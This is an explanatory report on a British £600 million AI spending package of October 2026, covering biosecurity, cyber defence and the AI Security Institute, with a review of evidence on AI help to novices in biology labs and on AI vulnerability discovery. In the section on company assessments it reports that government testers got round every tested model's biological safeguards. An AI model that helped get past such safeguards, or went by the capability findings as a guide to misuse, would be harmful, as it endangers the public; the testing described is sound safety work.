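# The UK's £600 million AI package of October 2026: biosecurity, cyber defence and the AI Security Institute

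## What was announced on 24 October 2026 and who will spend it

On 24 October 2026 John Healey, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (Britain's finance minister), announced more than £600 million of spending on artificial intelligence (AI). About two thirds of the money goes to defence against biological and cyber threats that AI makes worse, and to testing AI models. The rest supports British AI companies, chip design, regional projects and research on jobs. Healey delivered the Autumn Budget, the yearly statement of tax and spending plans, on 28 October.

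HM Treasury previewed the package on Saturday in a press release, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which said Healey would set it out "next week". The Budget was the formal announcement. The Treasury gave no reason for going early, but British governments commonly release parts of a Budget in the days before it, when a single measure does not have to compete with tax changes for attention. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, connected the plans with flaws that AI agents had found in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. Those flaws had forced government websites across Europe offline that same week. A package with this many parts was probably in preparation well before then.

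Andy Burnham, previously mayor of Greater Manchester, became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026, three months before the announcement, after Keir Starmer resigned and Labour held a leadership election. Healey was Burnham's first Cabinet appointment. The choice was unusual because, according to PoliticsHome's *Burnham's Cabinet* (2026), Healey had resigned as defence secretary only in June, over Starmer's plans for defence spending. He took the oath as Chancellor on 21 July, according to the record of the Privy Council (2026), and the October Budget was his first.

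Two other ministers put their names to the announcement. Kanishka Narayan is Minister for Artificial Intelligence, a joint post in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government for the Prime Minister, and the business and science department. He has the right to attend Cabinet, according to the government's list of *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026), by the law firm Akin, notes that he covered AI security, semiconductors and online safety at a more junior rank under Starmer. Dan Jarvis is Security Minister, a joint post in the Home Office and the Cabinet Office.

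### The list and its arithmetic

The Treasury wrote of "hundreds of millions", and reporters arrived at £600 million by adding up the parts. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) has the most careful count, but cautions that the government never presented the sum as a consolidated total.

| Item | Amount | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | £100m for an AI Biosecurity Lab; £65m for disease monitoring and for vaccines, treatments and tests |
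| AI Security Institute | £120m, additional | Testing AI systems, research, technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70m | AI tools that look for cyber weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | AI agents in cyber defence, including a £25m challenge fund for British firms |
| Security items together | £415m | |
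| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m, additional | Public investment in British AI companies |
| Sovereign AI's R&D Procurement Scheme | £60m | Research and procurement contracts |
| Local AI partnerships | £30m | Work with mayoral authorities |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m, additional, over three years | Research on AI's economic effects |
| UK Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18m | Chip design skills |
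| AI challenge prize | £15m | AI solutions to public policy problems, health care first |
| Other items together | £206m | |
| All items with a separate sum | £621m | |
| Research on AI, jobs and industry | £10m a year | Probably overlaps with the AI Economics Institute; outside the £621m |
| AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence, Manchester | No published figure | Expansion of the National Cyber Security Centre |

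Security items make up 67 per cent of the £621 million. A Sky News story, published by Black Country Radio as *UK pledges to spend £600m to defend against AI health and security* (2026), opened by describing the whole £600 million as money to defend the public against AI threats. But the story's own list of items includes a chip academy, a prize and money for regional mayors. The headline overstates the security spending by almost half. *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (Koopman, 2026) treated the same sum as a general AI package, which is more accurate, although little of it goes directly to workers.

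Ministers would defend the wider reading. Narayan argued in the release that Britain cannot rely entirely on technology built overseas, and that backing domestic chips and AI companies therefore strengthens national security. The argument has some merit, since a country that rents all its AI from abroad can lose access to it. But most readers will take "defence against AI threats" to mean work such as detecting pathogens or repairing servers, which a public stake in a robotics company does not do. The remaining £206 million is industrial policy justified on security grounds. The £415 million also includes some industrial policy, because the Cyber Shield's £25 million challenge fund pays British AI and cyber security firms. Without that fund, the security share falls to £390 million, or 63 per cent.

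Two other figures that circulated that week should not be added to the £600 million. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million of support between them, all in services and prepaid use of their models rather than cash. By Budget day, the total reported in the press had grown to more than £700 million, the figure given in *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026).

### Companies, chips, regions and jobs

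Most of the £206 million builds on schemes that already existed. Sovereign AI is a £500 million public venture fund that buys shares in young companies in the hope that they grow. The government launched it in April 2026. Its first equity investment went to Callosum, an AI infrastructure company, according to the *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan*. The new £60 million enlarges the fund by 12 per cent. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) reported that the money will also take the fund into "physical and industrial AI", meaning robotics, autonomous systems and advanced manufacturing. Unlike a grant, an equity investment leaves the state with an asset that it may later sell at a profit or a loss.

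The second £60 million is for a research and development procurement scheme, in which a public body pays a company to develop something the body wants to use. The company gains revenue and a first reference client without giving up shares. The government had already moved in this direction on 31 August, when HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) announced a competition for start-ups to work on problems in public services. The £15 million prize has a similar aim, but a prize rewards a result, so the entrants bear the risk of failure.

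The UK Advanced Chip Design Academy is one of the smaller items, at £18 million. Chip design needs skilled engineers and expensive software, and the academy's budget can train designers. Britain will still depend on foreign plants to make the chips they design, because a leading-edge factory costs billions. The Treasury placed its new investment in AI chip design in Edinburgh.

The £30 million for regions goes to partnerships with mayoral strategic authorities, which are groups of English councils under an elected mayor. Ingham reported that the partnerships will support local businesses, including small ones, and give workers AI skills. They fit a wider programme under Burnham, who set up a "No.10 North" on taking office to run regional growth policy. The government's slogan for that programme, growth "in every postcode", also appears in the Treasury's release about AI.

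The amount for research on jobs is less clear, because two figures have been reported. The Treasury's release highlighted £10 million a year for understanding how AI will reshape jobs and industry. The itemised lists include £23 million over three years for the AI Economics Institute, a government-backed body that studies AI's effects on productivity, growth, employment and living standards. Stan listed the £23 million "plus" the £10 million a year, as if they were separate. EconoTimes mentioned both but left the £10 million a year out of its total.

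A later answer in the House of Commons suggests that the two funds overlap. Catherine Fookes, a Labour MP, asked how the government was monitoring AI's effect on graduate and entry-level jobs. In the reply of 30 November, UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), the work and pensions minister Andrew Western cited an "additional £23 million" for the institute and no other research money. He would probably have mentioned a separate fund of £10 million a year on the same subject. The sums could also match. If the institute already had about £7 million for the three years, another £23 million would bring its total to £30 million, or £10 million a year. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and the government has not confirmed it in either statement. If the two funds are separate, the package comes to £651 million over three years.

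The National Cyber Security Centre will expand in Manchester with an AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence, which Stan described as a place to train government specialists in AI and cyber security. Sky News called the sum for Manchester "unspecified", so the measures of 24 October will come to at least £621 million if every listed item goes ahead.

### Frontier models and AI agents

An AI model is a computer program that acquires its abilities by training on very large amounts of data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that programmers wrote. Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time, so a model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next. A single general model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about virology. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins is not frontier AI, however good it is, though such specialised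 tools also matter to biosecurity.

Nobody specifies in advance everything a frontier model will be able to do, so developers and outside testers have to find out by testing it. This is why a government would want a testing institute. For example, the *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), given in April at the government's cyber security conference, described tests in which Claude Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic, found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that attackers can exploit and that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Human experts and automated tools had missed some of these flaws for more than twenty years.

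An AI agent is a system that carries out a task of many steps with little human supervision. It usually consists of a model like the ones above, connected to tools and run in a loop. A person sets a goal, and the model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command. Ordinary software performs the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action. This continues until the agent reaches the goal or stops without reaching it. An agent looking for vulnerabilities might read part of a program, identify a possible error, write a small test to trigger it, and try another test if the first doesn't work. With a chatbot that only answers questions, the user would have to carry out these steps.

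Attackers and defenders can both use such a loop, and defenders hope it will let them act faster. SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) quotes Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, who in May announced a blueprint for national cyber defence using AI systems of this kind, known as "agentic" AI, at machine speed. It is hard to decide how much such a system should be allowed to do alone. An agent that can cut an infected computer off from a network could also cut off a healthy one in a hospital. Stan pointed out that the October announcement left open how far the new tools would act without human oversight.

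### The public bodies

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks and how to reduce them. It advises and publishes but has no power to license models or forbid their release. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, is the government's technical authority on cyber security. It issues guidance to organisations and helps them respond to serious attacks. In October it worked with OpenAI to contain the PHP flaws, which agents running on an OpenAI model had discovered.

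Four established bodies cover the biological side, and they answer to three departments. The UK Health Security Agency, under the health department, monitors infectious disease and other hazards to public health and leads the response to outbreaks. The Animal and Plant Health Agency, under the environment department, does comparable work for livestock, wildlife and crops. Its work also matters to human health, because many new human diseases come from animals. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, and its site at Porton Down has long experience with dangerous pathogens and defence against biological weapons. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), also under the health department, decides whether medicines and vaccines are safe and effective enough for use in Britain. Vaccines designed quickly with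 AI still need its approval before they reach patients.

The AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit organisation outside this structure. The Treasury's entry for the other £65 million of the biosecurity programme lists monitoring and countermeasures as its purposes but does not name the bodies that will spend the money.

### Who oversees AI and cyber policy

Until July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for AI, cyber policy and science. Burnham abolished it within days of taking office. According to a government fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, where a new AI Taskforce leads overall strategy, supported by a prime ministerial adviser. Cyber policy went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport under Lisa Nandy, and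 science went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Record, a cyber security news site, noted that this separated AI security work from the cyber brief for the first time.

The split matters for the package because much of the threat it addresses comes from cyber attackers using AI. When AISI finds that a new model can break into a certain kind of system, the warning has to reach the NCSC, and then the people who run such systems. In SC Media UK's *How The UK’s Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*, Grace Carter of the software company Elastic asked whether different parts of government can keep AI and cyber policy coordinated, given how closely the two bodies need to work together. Yogesh Agarwal, who runs the company RightCue, feared that guidance and accountability would become less joined up.

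Carter also saw an advantage in AISI being in the Cabinet Office, where it is closer to decisions that bind the whole of government and guidance for the public sector could come faster. Jake Taylor of Filigran, another security company, thought the culture department was a defensible home for cyber policy because it now also covers telecommunications and the government's own digital services. These are all predictions made soon after the change by people who sell to the sector. Delay is the better-founded worry, because reorganisations take up officials' time and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will set new duties for organisations, was already on a timetable stretching towards 2029.

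Of the new money, AISI's £120 million clearly falls under the Cabinet Office, but the Treasury's entries for the Cyber Shield and the NERV Centre do not name a responsible department.

### A Budget announcement and a multi-year settlement

In a Spending Review, the Treasury limits what each British department may spend for several years ahead. The June 2025 review fixed day-to-day spending up to 2028/29 and investment up to 2029/30. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the review included £240 million for AISI and up to £500 million for what became Sovereign AI. A public body with a settlement like this can hire people on contracts of several years and sign for computing power in advance, because it knows roughly how much money it will have each year.

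In the annual Budget, the Chancellor makes small additions and cuts to those plans and adjusts taxes. Parliament still has to authorise departments' spending each year, and a department that receives extra money must turn it into posts, contracts and grants. Several months can therefore pass after an October announcement before much of the money is spent.

The number of years a sum has to cover also makes a large difference. The NERV Centre's £70 million would provide £35 million a year over two years, but only £17.5 million a year over four. EconoTimes's list gives a period only for the AI Economics Institute's £23 million. For AISI, the Sovereign AI Fund and the AI Economics Institute, "additional" means money on top of an existing budget, so the new sum understates what each can spend. The NERV Centre and the AI Biosecurity Lab have no existing budget.

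HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) describes the Budget's measures as fully funded over the forecast period and leaves ministers' longer-term vision to a 10 Year Plan and the next Spending Review. A prize can close after it pays out once, but a centre that scans the economy for weaknesses has to keep running, so its staff will need funding from that review once the October money runs out.

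## AI and biological risk before October 2026

The biosecurity part of the package is based on the assumption that AI makes it easier to cause biological harm. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says that more capable systems "could lower barriers to harmful activity". The evidence for this is mixed. AI models outscore PhD-level biologists on written questions, but in the largest laboratory trial they gave beginners little measurable help. That trial used models from mid-2025, and later models make fewer mistakes.

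### General models and biological design tools

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from data that includes textbooks and scientific papers. They can explain a laboratory technique to a beginner, suggest why an experiment failed and answer follow-up questions. The worry is that someone with bad intentions and no scientific training could get help that used to require an expert collaborator.

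Biological design tools are trained on biological data, such as DNA sequences or the structures of proteins. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape, and related models propose new proteins with a desired property. A beginner can do little with the output, but a trained biologist might use it to make something that does not exist in nature. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe how the field first thought about the risks. Language models would "raise the floor", meaning that more people could cause harm, while biological models would "raise the ceiling", meaning that experts could cause worse harm than before.

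Righetti and his co-authors think coding agents are eroding this division, because an agent that writes software could help someone modify a biological model or build a harmful one. In 2025, agents could operate protein-design tools but applied them inconsistently, according to *2025 in Review* by SecureBio, an American non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk. By August 2026, Anthropic had general models running a design campaign against 15 protein targets, and outside laboratories tested the results. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, a single target used to take protein engineers months. The aim was ordinary drug research, but the campaign shows how much specialist work a general model can now do.

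The ceiling seems to be rising slowly. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security non-profit, reported designed proteins that bind their targets about as tightly as antibody drugs do. The experts NTI consulted still called the period one of refinement. Biological models did poorly on cases unlike their training data and were particularly weak at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. A much-repeated example of the danger comes from chemistry. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (September 2026) described how researchers had run a drug-discovery model in reverse and generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. These were computer designs that someone would still have had to make and test. Most published experiments with people concern the floor.

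### Scores on written tests

Britain's own figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry, on topics such as experimental design and laboratory technique. It gave them to AI models and to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024. By late 2025 the best model's biology score was about 60 per cent higher than theirs, which works out at roughly 61 per cent of the marks.

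On biology questions about troubleshooting an experiment that had gone wrong, the experts scored 44 per cent and the best models a little over 80 per cent. Models took longer to pass the experts on questions that included photographs, for instance of bacterial colonies in a dish, and did so only in mid-2025.

AISI also tested whether models could write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Models first produced workable protocols in late 2024, and AISI had some of them carried out in a laboratory to check the grading. Non-experts who used a frontier model to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this would mean a success rate of about 34 per cent in the AI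 group.

These differences are large, but other AI models did much of the grading, and AISI lists validating such graders as unfinished work. Models also failed at some longer tasks. They could find the right DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to put them in the correct order to form a complete design.

### Novices in the laboratory

A written protocol is of little use to someone without the skills to carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which employees with no laboratory experience attempted the standard exercise of making bacteria produce a harmless test molecule. Some had an AI reasoning model and the others had only the internet. The AI users did somewhat better, but with ten participants the difference could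 easily be due to chance.

The largest trial so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, working alone and without instructions. Participants had to learn to pipette, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure genetic material. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

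The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three.

| Outcome | With AI and internet | With internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

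Of the differences in the table, only the one among regular attenders is statistically significant. Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group grew cells about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of the group got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

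The headline result is weaker evidence of "no effect" than it looks. The researchers designed the trial for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial lost most of its statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time. The trial provides stronger evidence against a very large effect.

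Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. The subject experts and practised forecasters surveyed beforehand expected 12 per cent to finish without AI and 27 per cent with it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought that if a future trial showed a fivefold benefit, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

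Written tests before the trial had suggested a bigger effect. OpenAI's o3, which participants could use, had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a commentary by one of the trial's co-authors for METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI models. The gap between test and laboratory was clearest in the DNA task, where models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells or a steady hand look like. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write the test questions in precise technical language, whereas beginners may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work.

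The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a more worrying conclusion from its internal studies, in which novices with an LLM succeeded at hard laboratory tasks and those who used it more did better. But it published no numbers for this and no success rate for people without AI. In the Cambridge trial, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. The Cambridge trial should count for more until AISI releases its results.

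### Whether newer models change the result

In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation, went back to the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on one part of the DNA task, choosing the right pieces from a set of 17. This is a computer exercise, so a language model should be good at it.

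The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who reached this stage as having chosen the correct pieces. Only 12 of them went on to make the right product, so poor manual skill looked like the main obstacle. According to the notebooks, however, many participants had ordered the correct pieces along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right pieces, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the manual work was as high as 41 per cent, about twice the 21 per cent that the first count implied.

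Bad advice explains part of the disappointing result. The reanalysis found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably show a larger benefit. The size of the increase is hard to estimate because Rodriguez and colleagues checked the advice and did not test new beginners in a laboratory. Even at 41 per cent, most people who had the right plan still failed in the laboratory.

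### The companies' assessments

Anthropic strengthened its safeguards before the Cambridge trial began. For the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it ran its own trial, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

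Based on this and other tests, Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model had crossed ASL-3, a threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) records that it therefore released the model with the stricter protections the policy requires at that level. "Could not rule out" is a precautionary standard, much lower than proof that a beginner could succeed.

Later trials tested people who already had training. In late 2025 Anthropic found that PhD-level biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 did almost twice as well on a written virus-reconstruction task as those with only the internet. In 2026 Anthropic ran two trials of Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. Biologists with the model earned 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those without it, although the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.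 Like AISI's tests, these trials assessed written work.

By September 2026 Anthropic was selling one model in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, with extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cyber security, and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions. An outside review by MCNAIR notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. The remaining question for Anthropic is whether a model can replace expert researchers or considerably speed up their work. MCNAIR found the testing for this too limited and called for more trials with people and for independent assessments.

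Real cases also point towards trained users. That same month Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude for worrying biological research, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stressed that they were scientists. Anthropic blocked them, though no law required it to. Safeguards have improved. The UK AI Security Institute needed ten minutes to get round one leading model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours for another released six months later, but it found a way through in every system it tested. Safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and in late 2025 such models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

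### The sceptics and the reply

Many scientists think existing precautions are enough. They argue that a would-be attacker needs tacit skill, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down. An attacker also needs living material, reagents and a working laboratory, none of which a chatbot can supply. The Cambridge trial fits this view, even though the researchers made the job easier than it would be in real life by providing the laboratory and supplies and breaking the work into separate tasks.

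Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which also found that professional researchers use AI a great deal but get less from it at the bench. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from laboratory records and asked AI agents what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. These are recent models, so the weakness is not limited to those of 2025. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that benchmarks built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. To replace these benchmarks, it made a test of 100 routine tasks from raw data.

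In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio, reply that sceptics use "tacit knowledge" to describe very different skills. They estimate that a person can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to run a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to harm do not require it.

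The trial gives them some support. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Jia and colleagues also cite the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM genetic engineering competition each year, but this is weaker evidence because those students generally have teachers and a university laboratory.

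The LabBench results are open to both readings. A one-sentence hint often led the models to the right decision, so they had the knowledge but failed to apply it unprompted. Usually only a trained biologist, not a beginner, could supply such a hint. The tasks also came from original research in drug discovery and genomics, which demands more judgement than repeating known work.

On balance, the sceptics are right about complete beginners using the models of 2025. Their argument is much less reassuring about people who already have training and access to a laboratory, because a lack of skill or equipment does not hold them back. Neither laboratory trial included such people. Access to materials is still a barrier for everyone, and it is the one a government can most directly strengthen.

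### Britain's strategy and the National Biosecurity Centres

British policy is based on the Biological Security Strategy of 2023, which covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks affecting people, animals or plants. It aims to make the country resilient to all of these, and a world leader in responsible innovation, by 2030. It sets 15 outcomes under four headings (understand, prevent, detect and respond) and assigns each outcome to one or more departments.

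The Starmer government published its last progress report, the *UK Biological Security Strategy: Implementation Report*, on 14 July 2026, six days before Burnham took office. Ministers claimed progress on every outcome and said that all commitments for 2028 were on track. They had some solid results. Fourteen departments and agencies now use a Biothreats Radar, which combines official data with public reports of outbreaks, and they relied on it during a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship that spring. Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, tested the response to an invented virus. A Pandemic Preparedness Strategy followed in March 2026, with about £1 billion in funding.

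The largest investment is the network of National Biosecurity Centres, worth £1.83 billion. It will rebuild the government's main high-security laboratories on three sites.

| Site | Agency | Funding | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weybridge | Animal and Plant Health Agency | £1bn | Main building in final design; contractor appointed; interim laboratories under construction |
| Porton Down | Defence Science and Technology Laboratory | £580m | Funding announced for a new laboratory |
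| Harlow | UK Health Security Agency | £250m over this Parliament | Business case awaiting final approval; no main contractor yet |

One list in the report places the £250 million at Harwell, where the vaccine company Moderna has a plant. This appears to be a mistake, because every other passage places the agency's centre at Harlow. The network's budget is about eleven times that of October's biosecurity initiative, and most of it will go on buildings that were years from completion when AI models were changing every few months. Before October, the government had also announced £115 million for defences against threats from AI, partly to use AI in biosecurity.

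### The gaps the government acknowledged

The UK government conceded in the same report that technology was moving faster than policy and leaving gaps in oversight, regulation and preparedness. One gap is that no law requires companies that make DNA to order to screen orders and customers, although British guidance asks them to. Ministers promised to decide within a year whether to make the guidance statutory, and to look at legislation on AI and biology when Parliament had time. Days later, Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which led this part of the strategy.

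Detection is weakest for pathogens that nobody is looking for. An ordinary test checks for one known disease, while metagenomics reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect new or engineered organisms as well as known ones. Hospitals using it for severe lung infections got results in seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. The government had planned to extend the metagenomics service from 10 NHS trusts to as many as 30, and had reached 18 sites. Only eight large hospital sites were sending results to the national system that monitors trends. Up to 20 of the eventual 30 sites should run all year round.

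Coverage outside hospitals was even more limited. A new wastewater system sampled 31 sites but tested for only 12 chosen pathogens. Air sampling in crowded places was planned for the following year.

Data was another weak point. The government had catalogued 49 pathogen datasets and wanted to add more than 70, partly to connect data on human health with data on animals, plants and the environment. It lacked a good flow of data from private veterinary laboratories. It also admitted it had been too cautious about adopting new technology. The laboratory network for establishing whether an organism had been engineered was not expected to declare its first operating capability until 2027.

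The government was vaguer about countermeasures. It promised a plan to close "priority capability gaps" in British manufacturing of tests, treatments and vaccines, but did not list them. Its other commitments suggest where some of the gaps were. Stocks of protective equipment needed replenishing, new rapid tests for priority pathogens were still being piloted, and a laboratory meant to process 13,000 samples in eight hours was not yet fully in service. The state could clean up after only small and medium-sized biological incidents. Vaccine research was further ahead. Moderna had opened its British plant in September 2025, and a Cambridge team had produced what the government called the first entirely AI-designed vaccine, initially targeting coronaviruses. Some of the work under the strategy is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how far it has addressed these shortfalls.

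## AI and cyber attacks before the announcement

The evidence for the cyber threat is more direct than the evidence for the biological one. During 2026, AI models found serious flaws in software used by governments and much of the web, and in some tests they entered the systems of outside organisations. By October the British government had its own figures on how many flaws such models could find, but it had published much less about how serious those flaws were and how many of them departments had repaired.

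### How a model finds a vulnerability

A vulnerability often comes from something the programmer took for granted. A benefits website, for instance, might check that visitors have logged in but not that the records they request are their own. Anyone with an account could then read other people's records.

A model looking for such a flaw starts with the source code, the instructions that programmers write. It traces where outside information enters the program and what the program does with it. Where a check seems to be missing, the model forms a hypothesis, in this case that one claimant can open another's record, and writes a small test to run on an isolated copy of the website. If the test opens the record, the flaw is real, and the model writes a report giving its location, the conditions under which it appears, the harm it could do and often a proposed repair.

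Conventional scanners mostly look for known patterns, such as a password left in the code or an outdated component. They are fast and cheap but would probably miss the flaw in the benefits website, where no single line is wrong and the code is faulty only because of the service's purpose. According to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a case study of a British pilot, AI models linked this kind of "business logic" with technical detail. They also traced vulnerabilities from one service into another, which conventional scanners cannot do.

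Models also report flaws that do not exist, or that another safeguard already makes harmless. The teams in the British pilot tried several ways of filtering these out. One team passed each body of code through six AI stages, each of which tested the result of the one before. In one case, the agent downgraded a finding after detecting a backup mechanism. A member of the team then checked every line. Another team ran conventional scanners first, then used models to investigate the results and combine them into possible routes of attack. A third department turned an audit of hundreds of services into five sets of reusable instructions, so that different people would get consistent results.

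The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that this structure mattered more than the choice of model, and that many models at or near the frontier did about equally well at scanning code. This helps departments with small budgets, but it also means that an attacker skilled enough to build a similar structure does not need the best model.

### Why the same skill serves both sides

An attacker can use a model in the same way to read code, form a hypothesis and test it. A defender then reports the flaw to the software's maintainers, while an attacker keeps it secret and uses it to break in. So a company that sells access to a model cannot easily tell from a request to check code whether the customer is a defender or an attacker. One answer is trusted access, where only vetted users can use the most capable version. SecurityWeek reported in June that OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.5-Cyber,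 a model for security work, to verified defenders.

Defenders have an advantage over attackers in that they can scan private code, and can do so before the software goes into use. Once everyone installs the repair for a flaw, no attacker can use that flaw again. But defenders have to deal with every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one way in. Publishing a repair also reveals the flaw. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of the software, work out what was wrong, and attack systems whose owners have not yet updated them. AI speeds up this comparison, so owners have less time to install each repair.

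### How capable the models are

Some of the best evidence that AI can find vulnerabilities comes from ordinary software. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026), a reprint of a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reported that a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had helped identify 271 vulnerabilities in the web browser Firefox. Earlier testing with a Claude Opus model had found 22, 14 of them high-severity. The total rose about twelvefold, but nobody disclosed the severity of the 271, so the number of dangerous flaws could have risen by less.

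By the summer, AI models were approaching the maximum scores on cyber benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. SecurityWeek reported scores of 85.6 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 81.8 per cent for the ordinary GPT-5.5 on CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that the industry was already redesigning its measurements in July. The testing company Irregular, which works with OpenAI and Anthropic, had released a new cyber benchmark in late June, and American federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process of their own.

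AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long series of steps to reach a target. Its hardest range imitates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had both beaten it. The report came less than six weeks after the Treasury announced its package, which suggests that plans for cyber defence can go out of date quickly.

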